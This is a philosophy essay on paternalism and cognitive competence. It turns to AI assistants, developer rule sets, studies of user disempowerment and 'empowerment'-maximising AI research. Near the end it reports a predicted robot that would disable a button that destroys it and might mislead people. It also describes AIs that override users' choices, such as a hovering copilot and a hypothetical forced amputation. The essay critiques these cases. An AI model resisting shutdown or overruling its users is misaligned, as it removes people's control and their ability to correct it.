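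In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, den Hartogh rejects the threshold and would weigh together the harm a decision would do, how much it matters by the person's own values, how badly overruling her would infringe her autonomy, and how well she can decide. Wikler's answer about surplus ability requires a threshold, so den Hartogh can't use it. But the only ability on den Hartogh's list is that of the person making the decision, so on this view the physicist's intelligence matters only if it helps him see harm that she has missed.

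### The moving threshold

Wikler returned to the subject thirty years later in *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). He imagined that some people had used technology to become far more intelligent, with an advantage over normal adults as large as the one normal adults now have over people the law treats as incompetent. People treated as incompetent may lose the vote, control of their money and sometimes their freedom of movement. Wikler asked whether the enhanced could rightly impose similar restrictions on everyone else.

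The threshold conception seems to rule this out, since the enhanced would merely have a larger surplus. But a threshold depends on the task, and people can change the task. Wikler notes that intelligence is a bigger advantage in New York City than on a farm. An enhanced majority could build a society as much harder than New York as New York is than the farm. His reasoning has six steps:

1. Adults have a right to run their own lives only if they are competent to do so, and others may restrict incompetent adults for their own good.
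2. An adult is competent if she can manage the tasks that independent life in her society requires.
3. The difficulty of those tasks depends on how people have organised the society.
4. An enhanced majority may organise society to suit itself, even if the tasks become too hard for people without enhancements.
5. If it does so, people without enhancements will be incompetent.
6. The enhanced may then restrict them for their own good.

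Renting a flat shows how this could happen. Suppose that, on an invented scale of ability, a man with a mild intellectual disability scores 60, a normal adult called Ingrid scores 100, and her enhanced neighbours score 160. Understanding an ordinary lease with a fixed rent takes a score of 70. The man needs help with the lease, but Ingrid can sign it on her own, and her neighbours' higher scores give them no say in her decision.

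Now the enhanced majority replaces fixed rents with contracts that recalculate the rent every night, using the tenant's electricity use, her job and every other contract she has signed. Enhanced tenants like these contracts because they can use them to cut their rent by a fifth. But following the contracts takes a score of 130. Ingrid still scores 100, so she has gone from 30 points above the threshold to 30 points below it. She changes her phone company without noticing that this triggers a clause in her lease, and by spring she has lost her savings. Her neighbours conclude that she needs a guardian, by the same reasoning Ingrid once accepted about the man.

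Even a soft paternalist could side with the neighbours, because Ingrid never knowingly chose to risk her savings and her choice may not count as voluntary enough. This makes the moving threshold a more serious problem than the old question about the gifted, who would have to overrule people who understood what they were doing. Today's gifted are also a small minority living among institutions that suit people of average ability, whereas a majority can usually change those institutions.

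Wikler's answer was a tentative yes, and he thought the enhanced might in some circumstances even have a duty to treat others paternalistically. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Human Enhancement*, a review of the book containing the chapter, calls it depressing. According to the review, Wikler concludes that neither conception of competence gives people a secure right to govern themselves if they are not clever enough to "navigate the society that the cognitively-enhanced create for themselves". If they insisted on that right anyway, they might unfairly burden the more intelligent.

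*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes this as a kind of "metaharm". Her neighbours' enhancement has widened the range of things that others may permissibly do to Ingrid, even though nobody has touched her or taken anything from her. The article cites a precedent in politics, where normal adults already run democratic institutions that some adults with cognitive disabilities cannot understand. If that is permissible, beings capable of far more sophisticated cooperation might seem entitled to run institutions that normal adults cannot understand.

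### Following a contract and running a life

In 2023 Gentzel replied to Wikler on behalf of classical liberalism, the tradition that includes Mill. Gentzel grants that liberals allow competent people to restrict incompetent people for their own good, but argues that liberalism does not let enhanced people do the same to people of normal ability. A liberal who protects Ingrid in this way has to deny premise 2, which ties competence to the demands of a particular society, because otherwise her rights would shrink every time leases became more complicated.

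There is good reason to deny it. For Feinberg, the task that qualifies people for the right is living their own lives according to their own values, which doesn't require them to understand every document their neighbours can. Most adults couldn't prepare the accounts of an international bank and would have to hire accountants, but nobody thinks they have therefore lost the right to refuse an amputation. Similarly, Ingrid can no longer understand a lease, but she still knows whom she loves, what work she wants to do and whether she would rather live near her sister or the sea.

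At most, then, the new contracts make Ingrid incompetent to sign contracts alone. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* argues against the law's traditional treatment of competence as all-or-nothing, and for limited guardianship, which can give people more freedom without removing protection they need. If Ingrid's neighbours used limited guardianship, someone would check her leases and leave her other decisions to her. The same goes for the man with a mild intellectual disability. Wikler's comparison can lead us to doubt some of the restrictions we already impose on others as easily as it can lead us to accept restrictions on ourselves.

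Wikler could answer that the complexity would spread in a thoroughly rebuilt society. Ingrid might face four thousand treatments for the same illness, each affecting her insurance, and a marriage might change the terms of every agreement she had made. A guardian who controlled her contracts would then control almost everything. Even then, she could tell an adviser that she wanted to live near her sister and never risk more than a month's wages, and let the adviser find a suitable lease. Patients do something like this when they choose an operation without understanding how the anaesthetic works. Ingrid would remain in charge as long as she set the aims and could dismiss the adviser.

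Advice of this kind protects Ingrid's right better than it protects her autonomy as condition. She would depend on explanations she could not check, and an adviser who misled her might never get caught. The liberal reply does nothing to prevent this real loss of control, but the loss is a strange reason to take away the authority she still has.

Liberals also have to fix the standard in advance, and their record on this is poor. In *On Liberty*, Mill limited his principle to adults with mature faculties, but he also excluded whole societies he considered backward and accepted despotism over them if it aimed to improve them. A low threshold that did not depend on a society's level of civilisation would have prevented that exception. Gentzel's conclusion is right if liberals adopt such a threshold. If they let the powerful judge who is mature enough, an enhanced majority could use Mill's exception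 against Ingrid.

### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2019) compares paternalism with epistocracy, or political rule by the wise. People claim both kinds of power on the grounds that they know better. Estlund defends what he calls weak anti-paternalism, the view that an interference is not necessarily justified just because it would prevent a mistake. Feinberg's position is stronger, since it holds that a person's own good is never a valid reason for interference.

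Estlund allows an exception, which he calls the competence gap proviso. Interference is sometimes justified if a person's competence is below some threshold and it would prevent sufficiently serious errors. Nobody may take over a quite competent person's decisions just to improve them. When leases were simple, Ingrid's neighbours could have chosen a better flat for her, but on Estlund's view they had no authority to do so.

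Estlund's point defeats the argument from relative ability. It is much weaker against the moving threshold, because once the contracts change, Ingrid's neighbours can say that she meets both conditions. She has fallen below the level that leases demand, and they would save her from serious errors. Estlund does not say whether the threshold in his proviso rises with the complexity of society, and his reply can protect her only if the threshold stays fixed as society becomes more complex.

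But Estlund also gives a reason to doubt the last step of the argument, from Ingrid's incompetence to her neighbours' authority. In another paper, he imagines a few citizens who know best what the state ought to do, and says it isn't obvious that they should rule. The blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes Jason Brennan's summary of this objection, though Brennan favours giving more power to well-informed voters: "You may know better, but who made you boss?" Even if Ingrid needs help with her lease, it doesn't follow that the people who wrote the lease should provide it. She might prefer her sister, or a lawyer who works only for people without enhancements. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* likewise treats the choice of guardian as a separate question, and recommends that parents, professionals and legal advocates share decisions.

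The enhanced might have a better case for taking away Ingrid's vote than for taking over her private life. Estlund points out that voters help make laws that bind everybody. A foolish vote by Ingrid could therefore help ruin her neighbours, whereas a foolish lease would ruin only her. Society already denies children the vote, partly because they would use it badly. Estlund says that defenders of democracy therefore need to explain why the usual threshold for voting is justified and a much higher one is not.

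One possible explanation is a right against what he calls asymmetrical subjection. In a democracy people are subject to one another's decisions, but nobody has a legal power over others that those others lack over them. The enhanced could break this symmetry by giving themselves extra votes or, even if everyone kept one vote, by passing a guardianship law that applied only to people like Ingrid. Her neighbours could then impose on her a kind of law that they would never have to obey.

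Estlund does not think the right to symmetry can be absolute. If rule by the wise would produce a far more just society, democrats have to explain why equality is worth the injustice it allows. His preferred answer is that political power must be justified in a way that is acceptable to people with a wide range of reasonable views, and people can reasonably suspect that an educated elite has hidden biases that cancel out the benefits of its education. Ingrid has good grounds for that suspicion, because her neighbours save a fifth of their rent under a system that ruins her, which gives them a motive to conclude that she is at fault.

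### Who has to adapt?

Premise 4 is that the enhanced may organise society to suit themselves. Many people would deny this, or at least add that those who make society harder to navigate owe something to the people they leave behind. They could provide support, such as free advisers, or keep some institutions simple. If either measure lets Ingrid manage her own affairs, premise 5 is false too, because she is no longer incompetent. *Ecological Engineering* similarly proposes that people reshape their environments to help them achieve their goals.

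Some supposed failures of intelligence already look different from this angle. Cofnas cites a study of the gap between patients' reading ability and the difficulty of the leaflets written for them. It would be simpler to rewrite the leaflets than to have somebody else decide for these patients.

Wikler's worry about unfair burdens is the main objection. Normal adults have not given up banking because some people cannot manage a bank account, and the enhanced could ask why they should give up more. With leases, they don't have to, because landlords could offer both kinds of contract and anyone who wanted a fixed rent could have one. Suppose Ingrid's neighbour pays 1,000 euros a month under the old system and 800 under the new. If offering both kinds adds 10 euros to his rent, he still saves 190. He can hardly call this unfair, especially as Ingrid had no trouble until he and the other enhanced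 people changed the rules.

Other institutions cannot have one version for the enhanced and another for everyone else. Enhanced drivers might react so quickly that they could do without traffic lights and cross busy junctions at 150 kilometres an hour. One driver with ordinary reflexes would force them all to slow down or would kill somebody. The enhanced may then have to choose between keeping their fast roads and letting Ingrid drive. If they take away her licence, they can justify it by the danger to other people, without relying on paternalism. They would also owe her another way to get around, since she could drive safely until they changed the roads.

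The reply from support therefore succeeds wherever the burden of helping is small compared with what the enhanced gain. That probably includes most contracts, forms and official procedures. The reply is weaker when simplicity would require the enhanced to give up something very important, such as a medical system that saved many lives but nobody else could understand. Ingrid could not reasonably insist that they abandon it, but she could insist that they explain her options as well as they can and restrict her only over decisions she cannot make even with their help.

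### Raising people's capacity instead of ruling them

Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu suggest improving people's reasoning instead. If a technology raised Ingrid's score from 100 to 140, she could follow the new leases and would need neither a guardian nor a simpler contract. This response is compatible with most of the argument, but it implies that the last step does not follow from the others. Incompetence would be a reason to restrict Ingrid only if nobody could remedy it in a way that left her freer.

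In *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues follow the philosopher Allen Buchanan in treating enhancement as a new version of an old practice. Schools also change what people's minds can do, sometimes permanently, and people generally regard this as good for society as well as for the pupils. Jefferson and colleagues argue that biomedical enhancements could similarly make people better citizens, for instance by making them more willing to engage with opponents or more interested in politics. They also consider the risk that unequal access would produce a politically skilled elite that served its own interests. Such an elite arguably already exists in Ingrid's society, so a fair offer of enhancement would have to include her.

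If Ingrid wants the enhancement, it is an excellent solution, because it gives her more options with her consent. It would build her capacity and return control of her affairs to her, whereas a guardian who signed everything would leave her with no practice in deciding. But her neighbours would have to stop raising the threshold. If they responded to her new score by designing leases that required a score of 200, she would need another enhancement just to keep rights she had before, and another each time they raised it again.

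Ingrid may also refuse enhancement, because she fears side effects or doesn't want it to change what she enjoys. In Feinberg's view, a competent adult's mind is as much her own as her body, so others may not improve it by force. Under Wikler's argument, she could lose this protection too. If the new contracts have made her generally incompetent, her neighbours can treat her refusal like a six-year-old's refusal to go to school, and enhance her against her will to make her capable of deciding. Their justification for altering her mind would be that she falls below a threshold they moved themselves.

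This is a strong reason to reject premise 2 and keep the threshold for self-government where it is. Ingrid understands what the enhancement would do to her and can say why she doesn't want it. Changing the wording of leases cannot make her refusal less competent than it was the year before. She will miss opportunities that her neighbours enjoy, and they need not compensate her for all of them. But they should not be able to make it impossible for her to rent a home without either a guardian or the enhancement. She has a real choice only if she can refuse the enhancement and still find a lease she can read.

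## AI assistants: doing what users ask while their self-government weakens

Ingrid's neighbours threatened her right to decide but left her abilities unchanged. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can weaken a user's ability to decide while respecting her right to do so. Suppose a woman asks one what to say to her sister, whether to take a job and how to spend her Sunday, and it always tells her. Nobody has overruled her, but she gets less practice in deciding, so her capacity may fade, and more of her life may follow judgements that are not her own. Forced treatment, by contrast, violates a person's right to decide in the hope of restoring her capacity.

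### What developers tell their assistants to do

Two leading developers publish rules for their assistants. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a rulebook with worked examples for the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, that mainly concern teenagers.

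Both companies start from an adult's right to decide. Anthropic tells Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives, and if someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only himself, to weigh his welfare against his autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. This is weaker than Feinberg's absolute right, because the person's welfare still counts. OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, and one of its examples closely resembles Mill's bridge. If live video shows a user working under scaffolding that looks ready to fall, the assistant should warn him, but if he walks away from a lit stove, it should stay silent until it sees smoke. The assistant cannot seize the user, as Mill's officer could, so the user decides what to do about the warning.

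Other rules deal with choices that may not be voluntary. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The assistant should suggest rest and a talk with a professional or someone close to the user, and should not search for flights. This is soft paternalism, and Marijke might be grateful for it. The rule against helping with suicide goes further, since it covers even a competent adult who has thought about the decision for years. An assistant can't examine her as a doctor could, which is a good reason for a blanket rule. The refusal doesn't violate her sovereignty, because her right to decide doesn't entitle her to other people's help, just as Feinberg's patient who wants to be infertile still needs a willing surgeon.

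Some of OpenAI's rules protect autonomy as an actual condition. The assistant may not steer users towards an agenda of its own, even by selective emphasis, because OpenAI regards forming opinions as a core part of autonomy and identity. It also may not form a relationship with a user that undermines her capacity or desire for human ones. If she asks whether to leave her boyfriend, it should help her work out what has changed between them and leave the answer to her. Users cannot switch this rule off, so a woman who has thought about it for months and wants a blunt second opinion may not get one. The rule therefore protects her self-government partly by disregarding what she asked for.

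Anthropic handles dependence by asking whether a person would endorse relying on Claude if he thought about it. If he needs a working program and doesn't want to learn programming, Claude can write it for him. This test resembles Frankfurt's for whether a desire is a person's own, and it has the same weakness, since months of reliance may change what he would endorse.

Rules designed to build users' capacity apply mostly to young users. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the teenage version can recognise when a user seems to be taking a shortcut with homework and redirect her to a study mode that asks guiding questions. It should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The argument for compulsory schooling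 also supports these rules. But OpenAI also places users in this version when its system estimates that they are under 18, so an adult whose age it misjudges may get guiding questions when he wanted an answer. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults, and tells Claude to adjust its answers if there are signs that it is talking to a child.

Published rules are evidence of what a company intends. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

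### What happens in real conversations

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests AI assistants for six behaviours that support human agency, using AI models to simulate users' questions and grade the answers. Assistants gave low to moderate support, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding the manipulation of users' values, so an assistant that supports autonomy in one way may not support it in others. Because the test simulates users' questions, it doesn't measure how the answers affect real users.

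In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using software that let them find patterns without reading people's chats. An AI model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that was not authentically hers, or act against her own values. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what a person really values or what she did next.

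Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for an assistant with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind was much more common in personal conversations, at about 8 per cent of those on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software. The AI's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a generous standard on a four-level scale. The ratings are good enough to show where the problem is concentrated, but the exact rates are less reliable.

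The conversations about actions are the most relevant to self-government. In one group, users asked what to say to someone they were attracted to, and Claude told them the exact wording, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before sending. These conversations ran for 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Users sent the text almost unchanged and came back for the next instruction. Most users accepted what Claude gave them, though they objected more often here than when Claude passed moral judgement on people in their lives.

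Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the danger had become real. They found such signs in people's actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations, about 270 of the 1.5 million, and in false beliefs in 0.048 per cent. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the assistant. But regret doesn't reliably show that a choice was not the person's own. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and someone whose message has just ended a relationship has a motive to blame the software.

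In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three dangers. Ratings fell well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against her values. They stayed above average when she had adopted a false belief, presumably because she did not know it was false. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. Still, if people disliked having an assistant decide for them, the ratings should have reflected it.

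Developers train assistants partly on what people prefer, often with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented requests, chosen to tempt an assistant into taking over, and used a standard preference model to pick the best. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often it picked a disempowering one. Training of this kind may not make disempowering answers much more common, but it will not remove them.

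### Testing people without the assistant

Sharma and colleagues measured what happened to people during a conversation and did not test what they could still do afterwards. They do not count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars, for example, does not count as disempowered. In Feinberg's terms, the study is more about the condition of autonomy than the capacity for it. To measure capacity, researchers have to take the assistant away and see how people manage.

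In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints teachers had helped design, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, and the tutoring version raised them by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised with only books and notes. The hints largely prevented this loss, but students who received them did not score clearly higher than those who had used only books and notes.

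Adults can also learn less when they use an AI assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. That half did not finish the task significantly faster, and averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for the others.

Both experiments show that people learn less when an assistant does the work. They don't show that adults lose abilities they already have, and a woman who forgot all her algebra could still govern herself well. The results are more worrying for abilities that people never finish learning, such as admitting their unhappiness to someone they love.

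### Influence without force

If assistants can weaken people's self-government, the question is when they should hold back for the user's own good. Feinberg's distinction between soft and hard paternalism is clearest when someone uses force. The man at the bridge made his choice before the officer arrived, so the officer can ask whether it is voluntary.

*Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) gives an account of paternalism that does not depend on force. A paternalist substitutes her own judgement for another person's, for that person's benefit, because she trusts her judgement more than his. She can do this by interfering with any of three powers. Recognition is the power to see an option as worth considering, discrimination is the power to weigh options and choose among them, and satisfaction is the power to carry out the choice.

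Cholbi imagines a recovered alcoholic who does not want her adult son to drink. She could keep alcohol so far out of his sight that drinking never occurs to him, which interferes with recognition. She could exaggerate its dangers, which interferes with discrimination. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she could hide a hard-drinking friend's invitation from him, which interferes with satisfaction. Cholbi thinks this last deception is the least objectionable because it serves a plan the son made himself, whereas exaggerating the dangers changes what he plans to do.

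An assistant can affect the same powers when a man asks for help after a quarrel with his partner. It might offer five versions of a text message and never mention that he could telephone her. It might call her "manipulative" after hearing only his side. Or, once he has decided to apologise, it might leave out a sarcastic line that would spoil it. He might find all three answers equally helpful, although the first two influence what he decides and the third only helps him carry out his decision.

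According to Cholbi, giving someone reasons is usually not paternalistic, because it leaves him to judge them. But he accepts George Tsai's argument that timing and tone can make it paternalistic, for instance when someone piles up reasons while pressing for a quick decision. Withholding information for a person's benefit can also be paternalistic, even if nobody stops him from doing anything. By this standard, an assistant that follows a rule against giving its opinion on a break-up may be treating an adult paternalistically, although it violates no right of hers. This doesn't require the assistant to look down on her, since Cholbi allows that paternalism can be unintentional, and in any case the people who wrote the rule judged that users should not get such an answer.

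These cases make soft and hard paternalism difficult to distinguish. After a man has discussed a decision with an assistant for two hours, its suggestions are already part of the choice that a soft paternalist would want to check. Giving him more information, the usual remedy, influences him further. An assistant cannot be neutral, because it has to mention some option first and leave others out. The best it can do is influence people in ways they can notice and resist, by giving its reasons, saying what it has left out, and not hurrying them.

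Much of what Sharma and colleagues found is not paternalism of either kind. When Claude told users that their suspicions of a conspiracy were correct, it agreed with their judgement rather than replacing it with a better one. An assistant could still do this if its developer forbade every form of paternalism, so protecting the condition of autonomy requires rules against flattery and false certainty as well as rules against taking over users' decisions.

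### Writing to Lin

Gareth gets tongue-tied when he is upset. One night he asks an assistant to write to his partner, Lin, about money, and Lin responds well to the message. Six months later, the assistant has written forty messages for him, about Lin's mother, his drinking and whether to have children. When Lin brings up one of these subjects at dinner, he goes to the bathroom with his phone. He is a competent adult, and he has asked for every message. The table compares three ways the assistant could respond to his next request.

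| Response | Right | Condition | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the message | Respected | Weaker if the messages stop expressing what he thinks | Probably weaker, for lack of practice |
| Ask what he wants Lin to understand, write the message, and offer to help him draft the next one | Respected, provided he can decline | Stronger, because the content comes from him | Stronger if he accepts |
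| Refuse | Not violated, because nobody owes him a message | Uncertain; he may find his own words or say nothing | Stronger if he writes it himself, unchanged if he uses another assistant |

For many requests, the assistant should simply write the message. If Gareth wanted a letter to his landlord, he would lose little by delegating it. His messages to Lin are different because people often discover what they think by trying to say it. If the assistant writes that he "needs space" and he sends it because it sounds reasonable, he may spend a week apart from her that he never wanted. That would be a loss of self-government even if the assistant's messages were all kinder than his own would have been.

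Refusing would treat him like the teenager with her homework, although he is above the competence threshold. On Cholbi's account, refusing for his own good would also insult him, because the assistant would substitute its judgment about how to conduct his relationship for his. The assistant has a better reason to refuse if he asks it to lie to Lin or frighten her, but then it is protecting her rather than him. She also has some interest in knowing who has been writing to her, and the assistant could fairly mention this to him.

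The middle response is the best of the three. Answering a question about what he wants to say takes Gareth a minute and makes it much more likely that the message is his. The Turkish experiment gives some reason to think that guided practice preserves more ability than finished answers do, though Gareth has no obligation to practice talking to Lin and may not want to. So the assistant should make the offer once, explain why, and drop it if he declines. Repeating it every night would be the kind of pressure that Tsai describes. The assistant could reasonably raise the subject again if something changed, such as if he said he could no longer talk to her without his phone.

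Gareth could also settle the matter himself by telling the assistant, on a calm afternoon, to make him write the first draft from now on, whatever he says later. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one from the same person, so if he types "just write it" on Friday night, the assistant should write it. That default is sensible because Gareth is annoyed and tired on Friday but still able to decide, unlike Marijke in a manic episode. A developer could give him a stronger option, such as a setting that takes a day to switch off. Feinberg would hold him to it if he had knowingly given up the power to change his mind at once. If he turned out to be wrong about wanting the setting, it would be off by Saturday.

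## An AI built to widen people's options

Gareth's assistant follows written rules about when to help and when to hold back. Some researchers would instead have an AI increase a person's "empowerment", a measure of how much her actions can affect what happens next. The AI would not need to know what she wants. Jacob Cannell makes the boldest case for this in his essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, arguing that almost everyone, whatever their values, would like more health, wealth and future options.

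### Measuring control in bits

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure as a goal that could suit any animal or robot. One of their examples is the board game Othello, in which a player with more available moves is usually better off. Similarly, sugar gives a bacterium more time to move around, and money gives a person more opportunities.

Counting a person's possible actions is not enough, because two actions may have the same result. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed from information theory. They treated an agent's actions as a signal sent into the world, and what it later perceives as the signal received. The mutual information between the two is how much, on average, the later state reveals about the action:

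I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the action and S is the later state. H(S) is the uncertainty about the state before we know the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and *n* equally likely outcomes have an uncertainty of log₂ *n* bits. Empowerment is the largest value that the mutual information can take, over all ways of choosing the actions:

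E = max I(A; S)

Suppose Nadia is in a lift with four buttons, and each takes her reliably to a different floor. If she presses them equally often, H(S) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The button determines the floor, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information is 2 bits. If she always went to the ground floor, the mutual information would be zero, although she could still go to any floor. Her empowerment is the maximum mutual information over all the ways she could choose buttons, so it measures what she could do rather than what she usually does. Here that maximum is 2 bits. The table shows how her empowerment changes if someone alters the lift.

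| What the buttons do | Nadia's empowerment |
|---|---|
| Four buttons lead to four floors | 2 bits |
| Someone removes two buttons | 1 bit |
| Two of the four buttons lead to the same floor | log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits |
| Every button leads to a random floor | 0 bits |
| Every button leads reliably to a floor other than the one on its label | 2 bits |

If Nadia believes a false sign that two floors are closed, her empowerment is still 2 bits, but she thinks it is 1. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the actual value objective empowerment and the believed value subjective empowerment. For longer plans, researchers replace the single action with a sequence of actions and look at the state several steps later.

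### Assistants that raise empowerment

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a method for assisting people. The method adds the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to a robot's ordinary reward. In one simulation, heavy blocks surrounded a person in the middle of a grid, and a robot could move the blocks but had no information about where the person wanted to go.

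A robot that tried to guess the person's destination succeeded in every trial when it had two candidates and one was correct. Its success rate was 55 per cent when the true destination was not on its list, and 50 per cent when it considered every square. It failed when it put a block on the destination, because the person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues. The robot that raised the person's empowerment always succeeded, but the person took almost twice as many steps as with the guessing robot whose short list included the destination.

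Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site. An AI copilot could change the player's commands but could not see the site. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one trained to raise empowerment, which kept the craft slower and steadier. To save time, the researchers estimated empowerment from how widely the craft's final positions varied over ten random continuations. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. They attributed this to an excessive emphasis on stability. Hovering also fits the measure, since a craft in the air can reach more places than one that has landed.

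Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a user study, the 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time, accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

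This resembles the best way of helping Gareth, which was to write the message but let him decide what it said. But a predictable passage may still be important. For example, a language model could easily predict "I'm sorry" in a message to Lin, but it matters a great deal whether Gareth decides to say it.

Each of these assistants serves one person, and helping that person may leave someone else with less control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. They trained simulated assistants to empower one user in grids with walls and boxes, and compared their effect on a bystander with that of an assistant that acted at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids.

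### Counting goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by the goals she could attain. The robot lists many possible goals, estimates the probability that she would reach each one if she tried, squares the probabilities, sums them and takes the logarithm to base 2. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, her power is log₂(1² + 1²), or 1 bit. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, she has a one-half chance of reaching whichever outcome she aims for, and her power is log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits. Squaring therefore rewards the robot for making her options reliable.

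The robot's estimates allow for human error, so it would not overwhelm someone with choices. In a simulation, a locked door stood between a person and most of a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

A follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives a similar measure from axioms and shows that the robot would sometimes ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and delay does her little harm, the robot waits for her to confirm an order once before carrying it out.

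Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. The robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. It might also mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when total human power increases as a result. Feinberg would object to both. People who choose to destroy their own machine have made a decision about their property, and the machine would overrule them to preserve their options.

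### What the measure leaves out

Empowerment comes closest to Feinberg's de facto freedom, but it depends only on how many different results a person can bring about, not on how important the options are.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that maximising empowerment can lead an assistant to block a person's goals. In the paper's example, a person has four possible goals and three turns, and the assistant chooses what she can control. It can block all four goals and give her seven switches that have nothing to do with them. She can flip one switch or none on each turn, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences, so her empowerment is log₂ 512, or 9 bits. Or it can freeze the switches and let her reach any one goal on any turn. That gives her 4 × 3 ways to succeed and one way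 to do nothing, so her empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches. For the same reason, it might give Nadia a lamp with 512 colours, which she never asked for, rather than let her out of the building.

The measure only partly captures autonomy as capacity. Nadia's empowerment falls if she breaks both arms, because she can do less. But it does not fall if she becomes too confused to choose sensibly, because the calculation uses the best way of choosing actions rather than her own. Heitzig and Potham's measure is better in this respect because it uses a model of how well the person actually pursues her goals.

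Autonomy as condition is even harder to capture. Feinberg's idle heir has enormous empowerment but does whatever his friends suggest. Some researchers, including Yang and colleagues, use "effective empowerment", the mutual information given how people actually behave. But a monk who always gets up at five and follows the same rule is completely predictable, so his actions carry almost no information. His score is close to zero even if he governs himself very well, and he could raise it by choosing his prayer times at random.

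The measure leaves out the right to decide. The calculation gives the same result whether a person asked for a change, refused it or never heard about it. In Feinberg's example, strangers drag a man out of a police state, and the measure would count this as a success.

C refused to let surgeons remove his gangrenous foot. Suppose he would have 11 bits of empowerment if he survived with both feet, 10 bits if he survived with one, and none if he died. His expected empowerment is 8.5 bits with amputation, which he has an 85 per cent chance of surviving, and 1.65 bits with milder treatment, which he has a 15 per cent chance of surviving. An AI that maximised expected empowerment would amputate, and his refusal would make no difference unless he could physically prevent the operation. It would also treat Marijke during a manic episode, whether or not she had signed a directive, as long as treatment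 left her with more options.

Commitments cause trouble for the opposite reason, because people make them partly to close options. Suppose Irena is about to marry Paul. Today she could end up in any of eight very different lives, which gives her 3 bits. After the wedding she could reach only four of them, which gives her 2. The wedding counts as one of her options until she goes through with it, and then her score drops. The AI therefore has a reason to keep postponing it, much as the copilot hovered above the landing site. If the marriage would open more options than it closed, the AI would have a reason to hurry her into it. Whether she wants to marry Paul doesn't matter in either case. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) say that perhaps the main safety risk of their own method is this kind of conflict, in which a person may pursue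 a goal that limits her capacity to pursue others.

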